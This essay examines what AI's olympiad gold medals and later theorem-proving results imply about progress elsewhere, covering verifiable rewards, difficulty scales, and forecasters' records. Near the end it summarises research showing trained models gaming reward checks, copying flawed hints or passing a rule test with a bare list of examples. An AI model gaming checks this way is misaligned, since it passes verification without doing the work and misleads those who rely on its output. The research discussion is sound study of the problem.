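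Hilton starts with board games and video games, where a program can score every attempt using almost no resources and researchers built superhuman players with relatively little effort. Mathematics has the same advantage because a computer can compare a number with the known answer or check a formal proof. But to surpass people, a model needs more than the fixed set of problems they have written. Hilton names two further requirements and thinks both can be met.

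One ingredient is a way to generate problems automatically. The problems have to cover most of the mathematics people care about, and their difficulty has to rise in small steps, because a model learns nothing from problems it always solves or never solves. For example, a generator could take a known theorem, drop one of its conditions and ask for a proof or a disproof. Lean can check either one, so nobody needs to know the answer in advance. The other ingredient is a reliable way to translate mathematical prose into a formal language, so that the model can't earn rewards for arguments that merely look convincing.

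Hilton contrasts mathematics with managing a small business, at which AI was still unimpressive. A shop's yearly profit is a kind of reward, but it depends on luck as well as decisions, and nobody can replay the year with a different choice. Guo and colleagues' training run used about 5.3 million attempts. A thousand shops, each reporting once a year, would need 5,300 years to supply as many. The comparison exaggerates the difficulty, because shops also produce daily sales figures and companies can build simulated shops, though a simulation is useful only as far as it resembles the real thing. Hilton expects companies to pay for slow, expensive feedback eventually if a task is valuable enough. He guesses that building the infrastructure could put such tasks two to five years or more behind mathematics.

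Failed attempts also do less harm in mathematics. In *What The AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Means for Science*, a neuroscientist who writes as Neuroskeptic (2026) explains that Lean lets a system prove small results one at a time and build on each one, confident that it is true. Neuroskeptic supposes that a vast number of strategies failed on the way to the Riemann proof, though outsiders don't know how many. Those failures did no harm because Lean rejected them. A biologist who builds on an earlier experiment can never be quite so sure of its result, and a company that tries ten thousand bad negotiating strategies on its customers will lose them.

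Marcus adds that the Riemann proof relied on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of mathematics written in Lean by hundreds and perhaps thousands of people over several years. He doubts mathlib is much use in biology, business or robotics, and says that a field like medicine has no such resource.

This explains well why AI succeeded early in mathematics. It is a weaker reason to expect other fields to stay behind, because people can build practice environments for them too. Mechanize, a company that builds such environments, predicts in *How to fully automate software engineering* that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards will soon run short of realistic ones, and says its immediate goal is to remove this bottleneck. Mechanize has a commercial interest in saying so, but if it is right, the shortage is real but temporary. The argument also covers the olympiad medals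 only if written proofs are easy to reward, because the 2025 models wrote in prose and Hilton agreed with a commenter that formal checking had probably not driven their success.

### Methods that outsiders can't examine

OpenAI's researchers called their methods general. In *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, Marcus and Davis (2025) called the result "awfully impressive" but replied that neither OpenAI nor DeepMind had explained why its system did so much better than earlier language models. Until one did, Marcus and Davis saw little reason to believe that the unknown techniques would work on any other kind of problem.

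Marcus and Davis also took the style of OpenAI's proofs as a strong sign that the system was "not simply a standard LLM, whatever it is". Earlier language models wrote smooth, textbook-like mathematics even when it was wrong, whereas OpenAI's proofs read more like an unpractised informal talk. On problem 2, a hard geometry question, Gemini gave the kind of classical argument that the problem's setters presumably had in mind, while OpenAI's model turned the whole problem into equations and worked through more than 300 lines of algebra. People expect a language model to be useful in many fields because the familiar ones are, but that may not hold for a different kind of system.

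The odd style suggests that training had changed the model a great deal, but a developer could get this result from an ordinary language model by rewarding correct proofs and ignoring readability. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar guess when he joked that reinforcement learning had taken the model "to within an inch of its life". Such training might have harmed only the model's writing, or it might also have narrowed its abilities. Marcus and Davis asked whether the new systems had become worse at other sorts of problem, which would distinguish these cases. OpenAI later said that the same model had excelled in a programming contest. This is evidence against a pure specialist, but programming contests are another field where a computer marks the answers.

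On 6 October 2026, fifteen months after the medals, OpenAI released a much larger achievement, hundreds of new mathematical results from an internal model. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) made the same complaint as before, that the company had not disclosed the procedure, the architecture, the training data or the failure rate. Readers could not tell whether the model wrote each proof in one go and then had Lean check it, or went back and forth with Lean many times. Marcus thought the system might be "a legitimate step toward AGI" or a clever combination of Lean and synthetic data "with no generality whatsoever", and he wrote that OpenAI's report gave readers almost no information about which it was.

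How much a model's success in mathematics suggests about its usefulness in other fields depends on its failure rate. Suppose that a model produced 300 results. If it attempted 600 problems, it succeeded half the time, and a scientist in another field could reasonably hope for help from it. If it attempted 30,000, it succeeded 1% of the time. That is still excellent for mathematics, because Lean automatically rejects the failed proofs. In a field where an expert has to check every answer by hand, the same system would be close to useless.

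Marcus rightly presented this as an argument for suspending judgement, since someone who doesn't know how a system works has no more reason to call it narrow than general. In November, when more was known about the Riemann proof, he leaned further towards seeing the AI as narrow, citing the proof's dependence on mathlib and on months of guidance from Levent Alpöge. As far as he could tell, AI could not have found the proof alone. Neuroskeptic was also unsure how to divide the credit, but noted that other AI agents had produced serious proofs within days without human input.

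Secrecy also matters less once a company releases its model. Outsiders can then test it on a legal contract or a set of laboratory results, even if they never learn how the company trained it.

### Winning contests and doing research

Kevin Buzzard recalled, in the remark quoted by Scientific American, that his gold medal was no help to the research mathematicians he met at Cambridge. In July 2025 he called it "a big open question" whether machines would progress from problems solvable with school techniques to those that require a deep understanding of modern research. Marcus and Davis pointed out that contest success is only loosely linked to research success in people as well. Many top mathematicians did well in contests and many did not, and many contest winners became competent but not outstanding mathematicians.

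Buzzard did, however, become a research mathematician. As a new undergraduate he lacked years of learning, whereas language models have already been trained on a large part of the literature. In 2025 that training did not yet make them reliable. In Scientific American, Emily Riehl described asking models whether various technical claims in her field were true. Their arguments tended to be right on standard topics and subtly wrong at the frontier. Every model she tried relied on an assumption that specialists know is false, that idempotents (operations that have no further effect when repeated) behave the same way in a certain infinite-dimensional setting as in the ordinary one.

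Litt (2025) named more specific obstacles that a medal-winning model might face, including long context, planning, consistency, unclear rewards and scarce training data. His own work shows why these matter. One of his recent papers ran to 94 very dense pages, and a model writing it would have to keep track of page 5 when it reached page 80. Another solved a problem he had been thinking about since 2017. A model working on that problem might go for years without a finished theorem that anyone could check, and it would have few examples to learn from, because mathematicians publish their proofs but seldom their abandoned attempts.

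Litt's argument is quite different from Hilton's because Litt thought these obstacles also held AI back in many other jobs. If models learned to plan and stay consistent over a long mathematical project, that would be good evidence that they could do so elsewhere. Success in mathematics would be much weaker evidence if models avoided the obstacles instead, for example by making an enormous number of short attempts and using Lean to select the good ones.

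He also wrote that some or all of the obstacles might fall soon, or might already have fallen, and he thought it likely that many or all of them would fall during his career. He was cautioning against reading too much into recent progress. Marcus and Davis were less guarded. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had predicted AI "world-class mathematicians" within a year, and they called this "pure fantasy". They argued that an AI system had proved only one theorem of even middling importance by itself, the Robbins conjecture, in 1996. AI had changed so much since then that this record was a poor guide, and AI settled a Millennium problem 14 months after they wrote.

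In March 2025, Litt bet Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Mechanize, that by 2030 AI would not be able to autonomously write papers as good as the best few of 2025 at a cost comparable to human experts'. He gave odds of 3 to 1, which make sense only for someone at least 75% sure of winning. By February 2026 he expected to lose, according to Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026).

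In an interview that September, Litt described the gap differently. He said models could now work through calculations, combine known techniques and search enormous numbers of possibilities, but were still weak at intuition, building theories and finding the right questions. The same month, 25 Fields Medal winners signed a declaration, which Tao (2026) published on his blog in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The signatories grant that language models can solve major open problems in many fields. But they describe solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, in a passage that the astrophysicist Adam Frank (2026) quotes in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*

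The sceptics first said that contests were not research, and some later said that research involves more than solving research problems. The later claim is reasonable, and Litt partly anticipated it in 2025 when he mentioned unclear rewards, since no program can grade the choice of which question to study. But it leaves much less for AI still to do in mathematics than the earlier claim did.

### Great theorems and ordinary work

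Mechanize wrote after the 2025 medals that automating mathematics would create less than 1% as much value as automating software engineering, which it called the hard problem. It suggested that laboratories should spend less effort pursuing gold medals. The company sells training environments for software engineering, so it has a commercial interest in this view.

Others disputed the figure. One critic replied that cryptography, a product of mathematics, had made online commerce possible. The investor Deedy Das pointed to quantitative trading, which relies heavily on mathematics and brings in $50 billion to $100 billion a year. If all of that counted as the value of automated mathematics, Mechanize's claim would require automated software engineering to be worth more than $5 trillion to $10 trillion a year. But little of the trading revenue depends on proving new theorems, so the example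 is weak evidence against the claim. Zvi Mowshowitz objected more persuasively that the value of automating something depends on how much more of it people would use once it was cheap, not on what they pay for it now.

A commenter on Hilton's essay suggested that companies in some industries may build and test prototypes because that is cheaper than hiring a mathematician and waiting ten years. If proofs became almost free, such a company could evaluate dozens of designs in a day. The commenter could not name such an industry.

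Frank argues that mathematics was always going to be vulnerable to machines that apply formal rules step by step, because it exists entirely within the rules of logic, as chess exists within the rules for moving pieces. The other sciences depend on experiments. Even Einstein's theories needed years of earlier work by people getting reasonable data from unstable equipment. Most of what scientists study, such as mountains, living things and societies, can't be derived from axioms, and Frank thinks a researcher has to exist in the world even to know what needs explaining.

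The comparison with chess is the weak part of the argument. Computers could follow the rules of logic perfectly for decades, yet by Marcus and Davis's count they had proved only one notable theorem on their own. Formal rules make a proof easy to check but do little to help anyone find it. Frank's other point, that AI can't anticipate what new and clever experiments will reveal, also applies to people, who run experiments because they can't predict the results.

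These objections don't affect his point about experiments, which would hold even for a perfect reasoner. If experiments take 70% of a biology project's time and thinking takes 30%, instant and flawless thinking would shorten the project by only 30%, unless it also reduced the number of experiments. Neuroskeptic similarly argues that physicists may benefit quickly, because getting the mathematics right is a large part of physics, but that a missing proof almost never holds up biology or social science. Hilton expects the largest effects in cryptography, programming languages and formal verification (proving that a program does what it should).

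AI research may be an important exception, since programs can score many of its experiments. Hilton deliberately left out the possibility that AI would speed up its own development. One commenter agreed that a gap between mathematics and other work was plausible but thought Hilton's conclusion might depend heavily on this assumption. The commenter estimated that fully automated research engineering could make AI progress about three times as fast, and that even this would shorten a five-year lag considerably.

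### Predictions that could prove the view wrong

The table sets out what each argument implies.

| Argument | In mathematics | In other fields |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics offers endless, checkable practice | Very fast progress, up to and beyond the best people | Progress depends on how cheaply a program can check the work. Software with automatic tests stays close behind, while management and laboratory science lag by years |
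| The methods are undisclosed | No prediction | No prediction until outsiders test the models. If a system is a specialist, it will be no better than earlier models outside mathematics, and perhaps worse |
| Contest skill is not research skill | A long delay between gold medals and important research | Models that win contests still fail at long projects that need planning and consistency |
| Theorems are remote from most work | No prediction | Major theorems bring early gains in cryptography and physics but little change in biology or office work |

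The major theorems of autumn 2026 count against anyone who expected a long delay between medals and research. But Hilton and people who hold the general-ability view both expected AI to advance quickly in mathematics, so only results in other fields can decide between them.

Hilton's forecast is specific enough to be proved wrong. Leaving aside catastrophes and AI that speeds up AI research, he doubts that AI will do more than a small share of the economy's work by 2033, and he expects world economic growth to stay below 10% a year while AI is already superhuman at mathematics. He would be wrong well before 2033 if models took over most white-collar jobs at about the time they mastered mathematics.

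A quicker test would compare two tasks that differ mainly in how easy they are to check. It is easy to reward a model for writing a program that passes a fixed set of tests, but hard to reward it for designing one that other engineers can still maintain five years later. If a new model trained only on the first task improved about equally on both, that would be strong evidence against the argument from practice.

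Comparing progress across fields is difficult because tasks that are easy to reward are also easy to measure. Epoch AI can run FrontierMath on every new model, but a five-year maintenance test can't yet have results for a model released last month. Published scores will therefore tend to show the fastest progress in checkable fields, even if models are improving just as quickly in others.

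## The case that the medals were weak evidence

In August 2025, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI disputed the assumption that the July medals had shown something new, which was shared by people who saw general ability in them and people who saw a narrow success. He argued that five of the six olympiad problems were no harder than problems AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything any system had solved. If so, an informed observer should have expected roughly five solutions and one failure. His argument depends on how hard the problems were and what people had predicted beforehand, and both are well documented.

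### A gap between medium and brutal

Burnham measured difficulty with a scale by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. *Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS)* (Chen, 2025) rates problems in steps of five, from 0 for a problem too easy for the IMO to 60 for one that no student could solve in 4.5 hours. Students from the ten strongest countries should solve a 15 comfortably. At 25, the middle of the practical range, they may begin to struggle. A 50 is "brutal", meaning perhaps fewer than five students solve it.

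Chen gave the six problems of 2025 difficulty ratings of 5, 20, 25, 15, 15 and 50, so none fell between 25 and 50. He has rated every contest since 2000, and among the others only 2001 had at least five problems at 25 or below. Only two earlier problems reached 50. The table shows what a system would have scored each year if it solved every problem up to a certain rating and none above it.

| Hardest rating the system can solve | Score on the 2024 problems | Score on the 2025 problems |
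|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 28 |
| 25 or 30 | 21 | 35 |
| 35 | 28 | 35 |
| 40 | 35 | 35 |
| 45 | 42 | 35 |
| 50 | 42 | 42 |

A system that could solve only problems rated up to 25 in difficulty and one that could solve problems rated up to 45 would both have scored 35 points in 2025, exactly the gold cutoff. On the 2024 problems, their scores would have differed by 21 points.

AI had already reached the lower end of that range. In May 2025 Google announced that Gemini Deep Think had solved a USAMO problem that Chen rated 30, and AlphaProof had solved a 40 at the 2024 IMO. Even the publicly available Gemini 2.5 Pro solved problem 3 of the 2025 IMO in MathArena's best-of-four test and came close on problems 4 and 5. Each of its four answers was chosen from 32 attempts by a knockout tournament, which took a lot of computation but no new training.

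A problem with a difficulty rating in the gap would have been a better test. One example is Problem 5 from the 2024 olympiad, which was rated 35 and which Burnham thought required real creativity. He gave it to OpenAI's o4-mini 100 times, and the model never solved it. The public version of Deep Think later failed on all six of its attempts.

The weak point of this analysis is the difficulty scale. Evan Chen warns that his ratings are personal opinions and "a whole lot of nonsense". In *MOHS was a mistake* (2024), he regretted publishing them at all, partly because they had set off endless arguments among students, who were often confidently wrong about how many contestants would solve a problem. The ratings also assume a well-trained student with limited time, so a long but routine calculation raises a problem's rating even though a computer may find it easy. In 2024, AlphaProof solved a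 problem rated 40 but failed on the one rated 35.

### An easy problem that models found hard

Problem 1, about covering a triangle of points with lines, has a difficulty rating of only 5. But no public model solved it in MathArena's test, although one solved problem 3, so judging by those results, solving problem 1 was new for AI models.

A person can picture the key step, which is to delete a side of the triangle and leave a smaller triangle of the same kind. Evan Chen's *IMO 2025 Solution Notes* (2025) covers this reduction in one sentence. The proof in Google DeepMind's *Gemini Deep Think for International Mathematical Olympiad 2025* (2025) reaches a similar reduction by counting points in columns.

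Suppose *v* of the *n* lines are vertical. The column *x* = *a* contains *n* + 1 − *a* points. If none of the lines is this column, the *n* − *v* non-vertical lines must cover its points, and each can cover at most one. So *n* + 1 − *a* ≤ *n* − *v*, which means *a* ≥ *v* + 1. Each of the first *v* columns must therefore be one of the lines, which accounts for all *v* vertical lines. For example, if one of four lines is vertical, it must be *x* = 1, because that column has four points and the other three lines can cover at most three.

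The same argument fixes the horizontal and diagonal lines. Removing all these lines leaves a smaller triangle, which the *k* sunny lines must cover by themselves. Two sunny lines can't cover a triangle of three points, because any two of those points lie on a line that isn't sunny. Four or more can't cover all the points on the edge. The remaining values of *k* are 0, 1 and 3.

Burnham thought the models used so much algebra because they lacked the spatial intuition to see that removing a side leaves a similar triangle. He guessed that they had just needed more thinking time to work around this. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* is more favourable. One contributor called OpenAI's answer "very human" and found Google's less intuitive but neater. Another praised Google's algebraic lemma because, unlike the geometric argument, it also handles the case of two sunny lines, which is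 messy in the obvious approach.

### A hard slot with a direct solution

Problem 3 is normally one of the two hardest in the contest. In 2025 it concerned functions *f* that take positive integers to positive integers and for which, for all *a* and *b*,

*f*(*a*) divides *b*^*a* − *f*(*b*)^*f*(*a*).

Here ^ marks a power. The contestant had to find the smallest constant *c* such that *f*(*n*) ≤ *cn* for every such function and every *n*. Because the condition holds for all *a* and *b*, the natural approach is to substitute convenient values, which almost solves the problem.

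1. Setting both *a* and *b* to *n* shows that *f*(*n*) divides *n*^*n*.
2. Let *p* be a prime with *f*(*p*) greater than 1. Setting *a* to *p* and using a standard theorem about primes shows that *p* divides *b* − *f*(*b*) for every *b*. If there are infinitely many such primes, then *f*(*b*) always equals *b*. If not, a short extra argument shows that *f*(*p*) = 1 for every odd prime *p*.
3. In the second case, suppose that an odd prime *r* divides *f*(*n*). By step 1 it also divides *n*. Setting *a* to *n* and *b* to *r* shows that *r* divides *r*^*n* − 1, which is impossible. So *f*(*n*) is a power of 2.
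4. Setting *b* to 5 shows that *f*(*n*) divides 5^*n* − 1. The largest power of 2 that divides this number is four times the largest that divides *n*, so *f*(*n*) is at most 4*n*. When *n* is 4, for example, 5^4 − 1 = 624 = 16 × 39, and *f*(4) is at most 16.
5. A function with *f*(4) = 16, the value 2 at all other even numbers and the value 1 at odd numbers meets the condition, so *c* = 4.

This is Chen's solution, and both companies' models followed nearly the same path. The most interesting difference is in step 2, where Chen uses a theorem of Dirichlet about primes and Google DeepMind's proof doesn't. It multiplies together the primes for which *f*(*p*) is greater than 1, calls the product *M*, and shows that every other prime leaves remainder 1 on division by *M*. If *M* is greater than 2, any prime factor of *M* − 1 breaks this rule, because it is smaller than *M* and so can't leave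 remainder 1. The trick is neat, but the proof is still the same kind as Chen's.

A direct approach also works well on problems 4 and 5. In problem 4, each term of an infinite sequence is the sum of the three largest proper divisors of the term before it, as in 72, 78, 78, ... If some term were not divisible by 6, the sequence would shrink forever, which is impossible for positive integers, so every term must be divisible by 6. The rest is mostly checking cases. Problem 5 is a two-player game that one player can win by choosing 0 repeatedly and then a number large enough to leave the opponent without a legal move.

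### Why problem 6 was different

In Problem 6, the contestant has to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles needed to cover a 2025 by 2025 grid so that each row and each column has exactly one uncovered square. An obvious arrangement leaves the diagonal uncovered and uses 4,048 tiles.

Leaving the diagonal uncovered is not the best arrangement, as a 4-by-4 grid shows. It takes six tiles there, but five are enough if the uncovered squares are the second in the first row, the fourth in the second, the first in the third and the third in the fourth. A 2-by-2 tile then fits in the centre, with four two-square tiles around it like a pinwheel. On the full grid, the same pattern uses 44 × 44 = 1,936 square tiles and another 176 around the edge, or 2,112 in total. Chen points out that the pattern also appears in the floor of the airport nearest to the contest.

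Anyone who finds the pattern still has to prove that no other arrangement uses fewer tiles. Burnham wrote that hard olympiad problems require a new idea, general truths about the subject and many steps, and that this one requires a lot of all three. Since no system got even partial credit, he inferred that no language model had found the number 2,112. That December, when the answer had been public for months, the case study *Vibe Reasoning* (2025) presented a solution that human researchers had reached with GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

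Burnham thought that failure on such a problem ruled out only extremely rapid progress. His claim was about what the contest could measure, and the models may well have been better than it could show.

### Five proofs without a gap

Burnham conceded that the medals showed a real gain in reliability. Each model could submit only one answer to each problem, and all five of its proofs were complete. If a model has probability *p* of correctly proving a problem of this difficulty, and the problems are independent, it gets all five right with probability *p*⁵. When *p* is 50%, that is only about 3%. For an even chance of getting all five right, *p* would have to be about 87%.

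This is a big improvement on the public models, which earned less than 40% of the marks. It may also matter outside mathematics. As Burnham noted, no program can check a proof in ordinary prose, but people have well-developed standards for judging one. If language models can learn to meet such standards, they may become reliable in other fields where people can recognize good work. For a user who has to check every answer, going from one success in three to nearly nine in ten could be more useful than solving one extraordinary problem.

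*The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) gives a different reply, based on the trend. No AI system could score a point at the IMO in 2023. A specialised system came within a point of gold in 2024, and in 2025 several systems claimed gold, about half of them working purely in natural language. On this view, the 2025 results mattered because a general method had caught up with one that experts had designed for the task.

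Burnham did not think the contest showed which kind of system was better at hard problems. The hardest problem AlphaProof had solved was rated 40 for difficulty. No 2025 problem was rated between 25 and 50, so the language models had no chance to match that result. Harmonic's specialised system, which solved the same five problems, had no chance to either. People had translated the problem statements for that system by hand, according to *Aristotle* (2025). The language models needed no translators and worked within the students' time limit, and both are real advances however hard the problems were.

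### What Burnham had predicted

In August, Burnham judged the result by a standard he had published before the contest, in a preview for Epoch AI. He wrote there that a language model that won gold would have improved at proofs, but that this might be relevant only to helping mathematicians. He said the most interesting result would be evidence of creative problem-solving.

His numerical forecasts were less accurate. He gave a 60% chance that at least one language model would solve three problems, enough for bronze or silver, and two models solved five. He gave only a 5% chance that any language model would solve problem 3 or 6, or find a creative solution to another problem, but both companies' models solved problem 3.

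Much of this miss came from the unusually easy problem 3. Chen rated the difficulty of a problem 3 or 6 at 25 or below in only three of the 25 contests from 2000 to 2024. So even someone certain that models could solve every problem rated up to 25, and none rated higher, should have given such a result only about a 12% chance. Burnham's low forecast is compatible with his later claim that the problems were easy, though he also underestimated how many of the easier ones the models would solve.

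### The bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky

In November 2021 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had been at the 2008 IMO, argued with Eliezer Yudkowsky about how soon AI would win a gold medal. Christiano set out their predictions the following year in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance that an AI would earn gold in one of the contests from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of those years.

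Yudkowsky and Christiano were betting for credit as forecasters, and Christiano worked out the amounts in advance. Yudkowsky had given a gold a 16% chance and Christiano 8%. A gold was therefore twice as probable under Yudkowsky's forecast, a likelihood ratio of 2, which is one "bit" of evidence. If there was no gold, the ratio was 92/84, or about 1.1, in Christiano's favor, which is only about an eighth of a bit. Yudkowsky stood to gain more because he had given a higher probability to something that both men thought unlikely.

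Manifold also had a prediction market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, that would resolve to yes if either man acknowledged success. According to a commenter on Christiano's post, it resolved to yes after Christiano confirmed the result. Yudkowsky therefore won his bit. Both men had been more cautious than the market, where one early trader reported pushing the price down from 58% to 40%.

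Christiano was right about the hardest problem. His rule for choosing it picked problem 6, unless problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, in which case it picked problem 3. That exception applied in 2024, when AlphaProof solved problem 6 but not problem 3. In 2025 the rule picked problem 6, which no system solved. Yudkowsky had given no probability for this question, so nobody can calculate how much credit Christiano should get.

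Commenters under the post also anticipated Burnham's argument by three years. One, a former silver medallist who had served on the jury of a harder contest, said a dedicated program might score 35 points on the 2015 IMO without being remotely able to solve the remaining problem. Christiano agreed that luck mattered. With four contests to choose from, he thought one was fairly likely to suit machines, and he said this accounted for most of his probability of a gold.

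### How far a factor of two can move someone

Christiano also said that a gold might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. Transformative AI here means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. His odds would go from 1:3 to 2:3, so the likelihood ratio is again 2. The match with the bet is a coincidence, because this ratio compares two possible futures, while the ratio in the bet compared two forecasters.

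If a gold medal had an 8% chance overall and was twice as likely in a world with transformative AI by 2040 as in one without, its chance was 12.8% in the first world and 6.4% in the second. If no AI had won gold, Christiano's probability of transformative AI by 2040 would have fallen only from 25% to about 24%.

Suppose now that three people agree completely about the strength of this evidence but started from different probabilities.

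| Probability before | Odds before | Odds after a ratio of 2 | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 to 19 | 2 to 19 | 9.5% |
| 25% | 1 to 3 | 2 to 3 | 40% |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 8 to 1 | 89% |

The sceptic's probability nearly doubles, but the sceptic still thinks transformative AI by 2040 is very unlikely. The believer, already nearly sure, becomes a little surer. The gap between them grows from 75 percentage points to about 79. Two people can therefore sound opposed about the same medal while agreeing on what it showed. The sceptic would need five independent results of this strength to go above 50%.

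A ratio of 2 is also too high for what happened. Christiano had written that he would update somewhat less if an AI won gold in only some years and could not solve the hardest problems. A ratio of 1.5, for example, would raise his 25% to 33%. That change is noticeable, but a person could reasonably call the evidence for it weak.

### A run of forecasts that were too low

Repeated surprises in the same direction suggest that a forecaster has misjudged something, though a single surprise may be luck. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the forecasts from a 2022 tournament among 169 experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records of forecasting world events). Superforecasters gave an IMO gold by 2025 a probability of 2.3%, and experts gave it 8.6%. By the same arithmetic as in the bet, the medal favours the experts over the superforecasters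 by a factor of 3.7.

The tournament also included three other AI tests, covering mathematics, general knowledge and the reading of long texts. Experts had given probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% to the scores that models achieved, while superforecasters had given only 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%. Multiplying the ratios of the experts' probabilities to the superforecasters' for all four results, including the medal, gives about 65, or six bits. This is an overestimate, because all four results depended on how fast language models improved, and anyone who misjudged that would be wrong about them all. The four results are still stronger evidence than the medal alone. The same forecasters expected far more progress in removing carbon dioxide from the air than there was, so their low probabilities for AI don't reflect a general caution about technology.

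Forecasters continued to underestimate AI after the medals. In *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) graded his own forecasts and those of others. In August 2025 or soon after, he had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd was more optimistic than most others on the same forecasting panel.

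Part of that error came from faulty problems in the benchmark, which Epoch AI corrected in June 2026. If those problems had limited even a perfect solver to about 67%, then 94% on the corrected version corresponds to roughly 63% on the version Todd was forecasting, which is still about twice his prediction.

Forecasts of research results were less accurate. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median forecast was that AI would solve an unsolved problem like the Millennium problems in about 2054. Todd gave this a 7% chance of happening by December 2027. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium problems.

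Some forecasters expected AI to progress about as fast as it did. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of 421 people whose median prediction for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%. The result was 40.7%. They slightly overestimated progress on one software test and underestimated it on a cybersecurity test. Most of those with experience in AI had five years or less, and half of all respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. On Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021), the median forecast was at one point April 2026, and NVIDIA's open model reached an officially graded gold score in July 2026.

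Simple extrapolation often did well too. Individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament failed to beat an algorithm that just continued the current trend. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), Christian Szegedy predicted in 2020 that computers would surpass people at proving theorems by 2030, given that they had surpassed people at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s. Mathematicians took the prediction for a joke because it rested on two data points, but it now looks conservative.

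However, someone looking back can always find a trend that fits. One forum post, *LLM Gold on the IMO was predictable using METR HCAST extrapolation*, started from 20-minute tasks that a model could complete, doubled the length three times to get 160 minutes, and compared the result with the 90 minutes students have for each olympiad problem. A reader replied that "was predictable" is suspicious, because anyone who had made the prediction would have written "was predicted".

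### What the run says about timelines

The record gives people who expected slow progress in mathematics good reason to change their minds. It gives less reason to those who expected high scores but thought the scores would mean little. Epoch AI cites Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, as someone whose long timelines rest partly on doubts about benchmarks. In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected this later. The Forecasting Research Institute likewise found almost no correlation between accuracy on its short-term questions and beliefs about long-term risks, although only 38 of its 172 questions had been settled.

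A forecaster can underestimate the speed of progress in mathematics and still be roughly right about other work. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra gave an 80% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem of that year's IMO, and it did. When she scored her predictions that August on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026), she found that progress was well ahead of them in mathematics, a little ahead in game playing and game design, and about on schedule in video and practical organisation. AI had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions in mathematics, but she saw no sign that it could organise a wedding for 100 guests. Overall, her milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had expected, but she did not think she should automatically raise her probabilities for the most extreme ones.

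## Whether a written proof is easy to reward

AI exceeded Cotra's predictions by a wide margin in mathematics but not in practical organisation, perhaps because mathematics is easy to reward. But the medal-winning models of 2025 wrote their proofs in prose, and people disagree about whether prose proofs are easy to reward. If they are hard to reward, the methods behind the medals may also work in other fields where only an expert can judge an attempt. Otherwise, the medals were one more success in a field where developers can easily reward good work.

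### Hard compared with what

OpenAI's researchers described olympiad proofs as hard to verify. Noam Brown wrote that they are pages long and take experts hours to grade, and he told Sequoia Capital that he couldn't grade them himself, though he had majored in mathematics. A critic on LessWrong was surprised that nobody had challenged this description. The critic did not consider proofs hard to verify, because anyone can in principle translate one into a formal language and have a computer check it. The critic suspected that training had exploited this by building something like a proof checker inside the model. If so, the method might fail wherever no such checker can exist.

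Another commenter replied that Brown probably meant "substantially harder to verify" than a number, and on that reading both sides are right. A program can check an integer in a fraction of a second. An expert may need hours to check an olympiad proof, but competent experts nearly always agree about it in the end. It may take years to find out whether a business plan works, and even then its success may have been luck. A method's success on prose proofs is therefore some evidence that it will work on tasks that experts can judge in a few hours with little disagreement, but much weaker evidence that it will work on business plans.

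Neither OpenAI nor Google has published how it rewarded proofs in training. Other developers have published their methods, which use the Lean compiler, a program that compares final answers, or a second model that grades each proof by a rubric (a written set of criteria).

### Matching a final answer

Comparing two numbers takes almost no compute, but someone has to know the right answer in advance, so the method can't be used on open problems or on theorems that have no final answer. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained this way still often write invalid proofs and accept proofs with obvious flaws, because the method ignores the reasoning.

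An experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows how a model can exploit a check that covers too little of its answer. The model has to replace each of six items with a pair of digits, each 1 or 2, but the reward program checks only the last pair. Every prompt also contains a hint in which the last pair is right but the rest contains a mistake. A model that copies the hint gets the same reward as one that works out all six pairs, so the reward does not favor working them out.

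*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) describes a similar weakness in tasks where a model has to infer a general rule from labelled examples. The trained models passed the check without doing the reasoning the task was supposed to require. For instance, a program that only tests a proposed rule on the given examples will also accept a list of those examples, which contains no rule.

### Compiling a proof in Lean

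Lean rejects any proof with a gap, so a model can't earn a reward through two mistakes that cancel. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) explains how Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof, its 2024 system. AlphaProof builds a proof from tactics, which are commands that simplify or split the current goal. It loses one point for each tactic, so shorter proofs score higher. When a goal splits into parts, only the longest part counts. A proof with parts of 5 and 9 tactics scores −9, while one with two parts of 7 scores −7, although both total 14 tactics. This encourages the system to divide a hard problem into pieces of similar difficulty.

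AlphaProof needed far more practice problems than people had written in Lean, so the researchers trained a language model to translate ordinary problems into Lean. It turned about 1 million problems into about 80 million formal ones by producing several versions of each. Some translations were wrong, but a mistranslated problem is still a definite statement that the system can try to prove or disprove. This comes close to the automatic supply of problems that Jacob Hilton thought superhuman mathematics would need.

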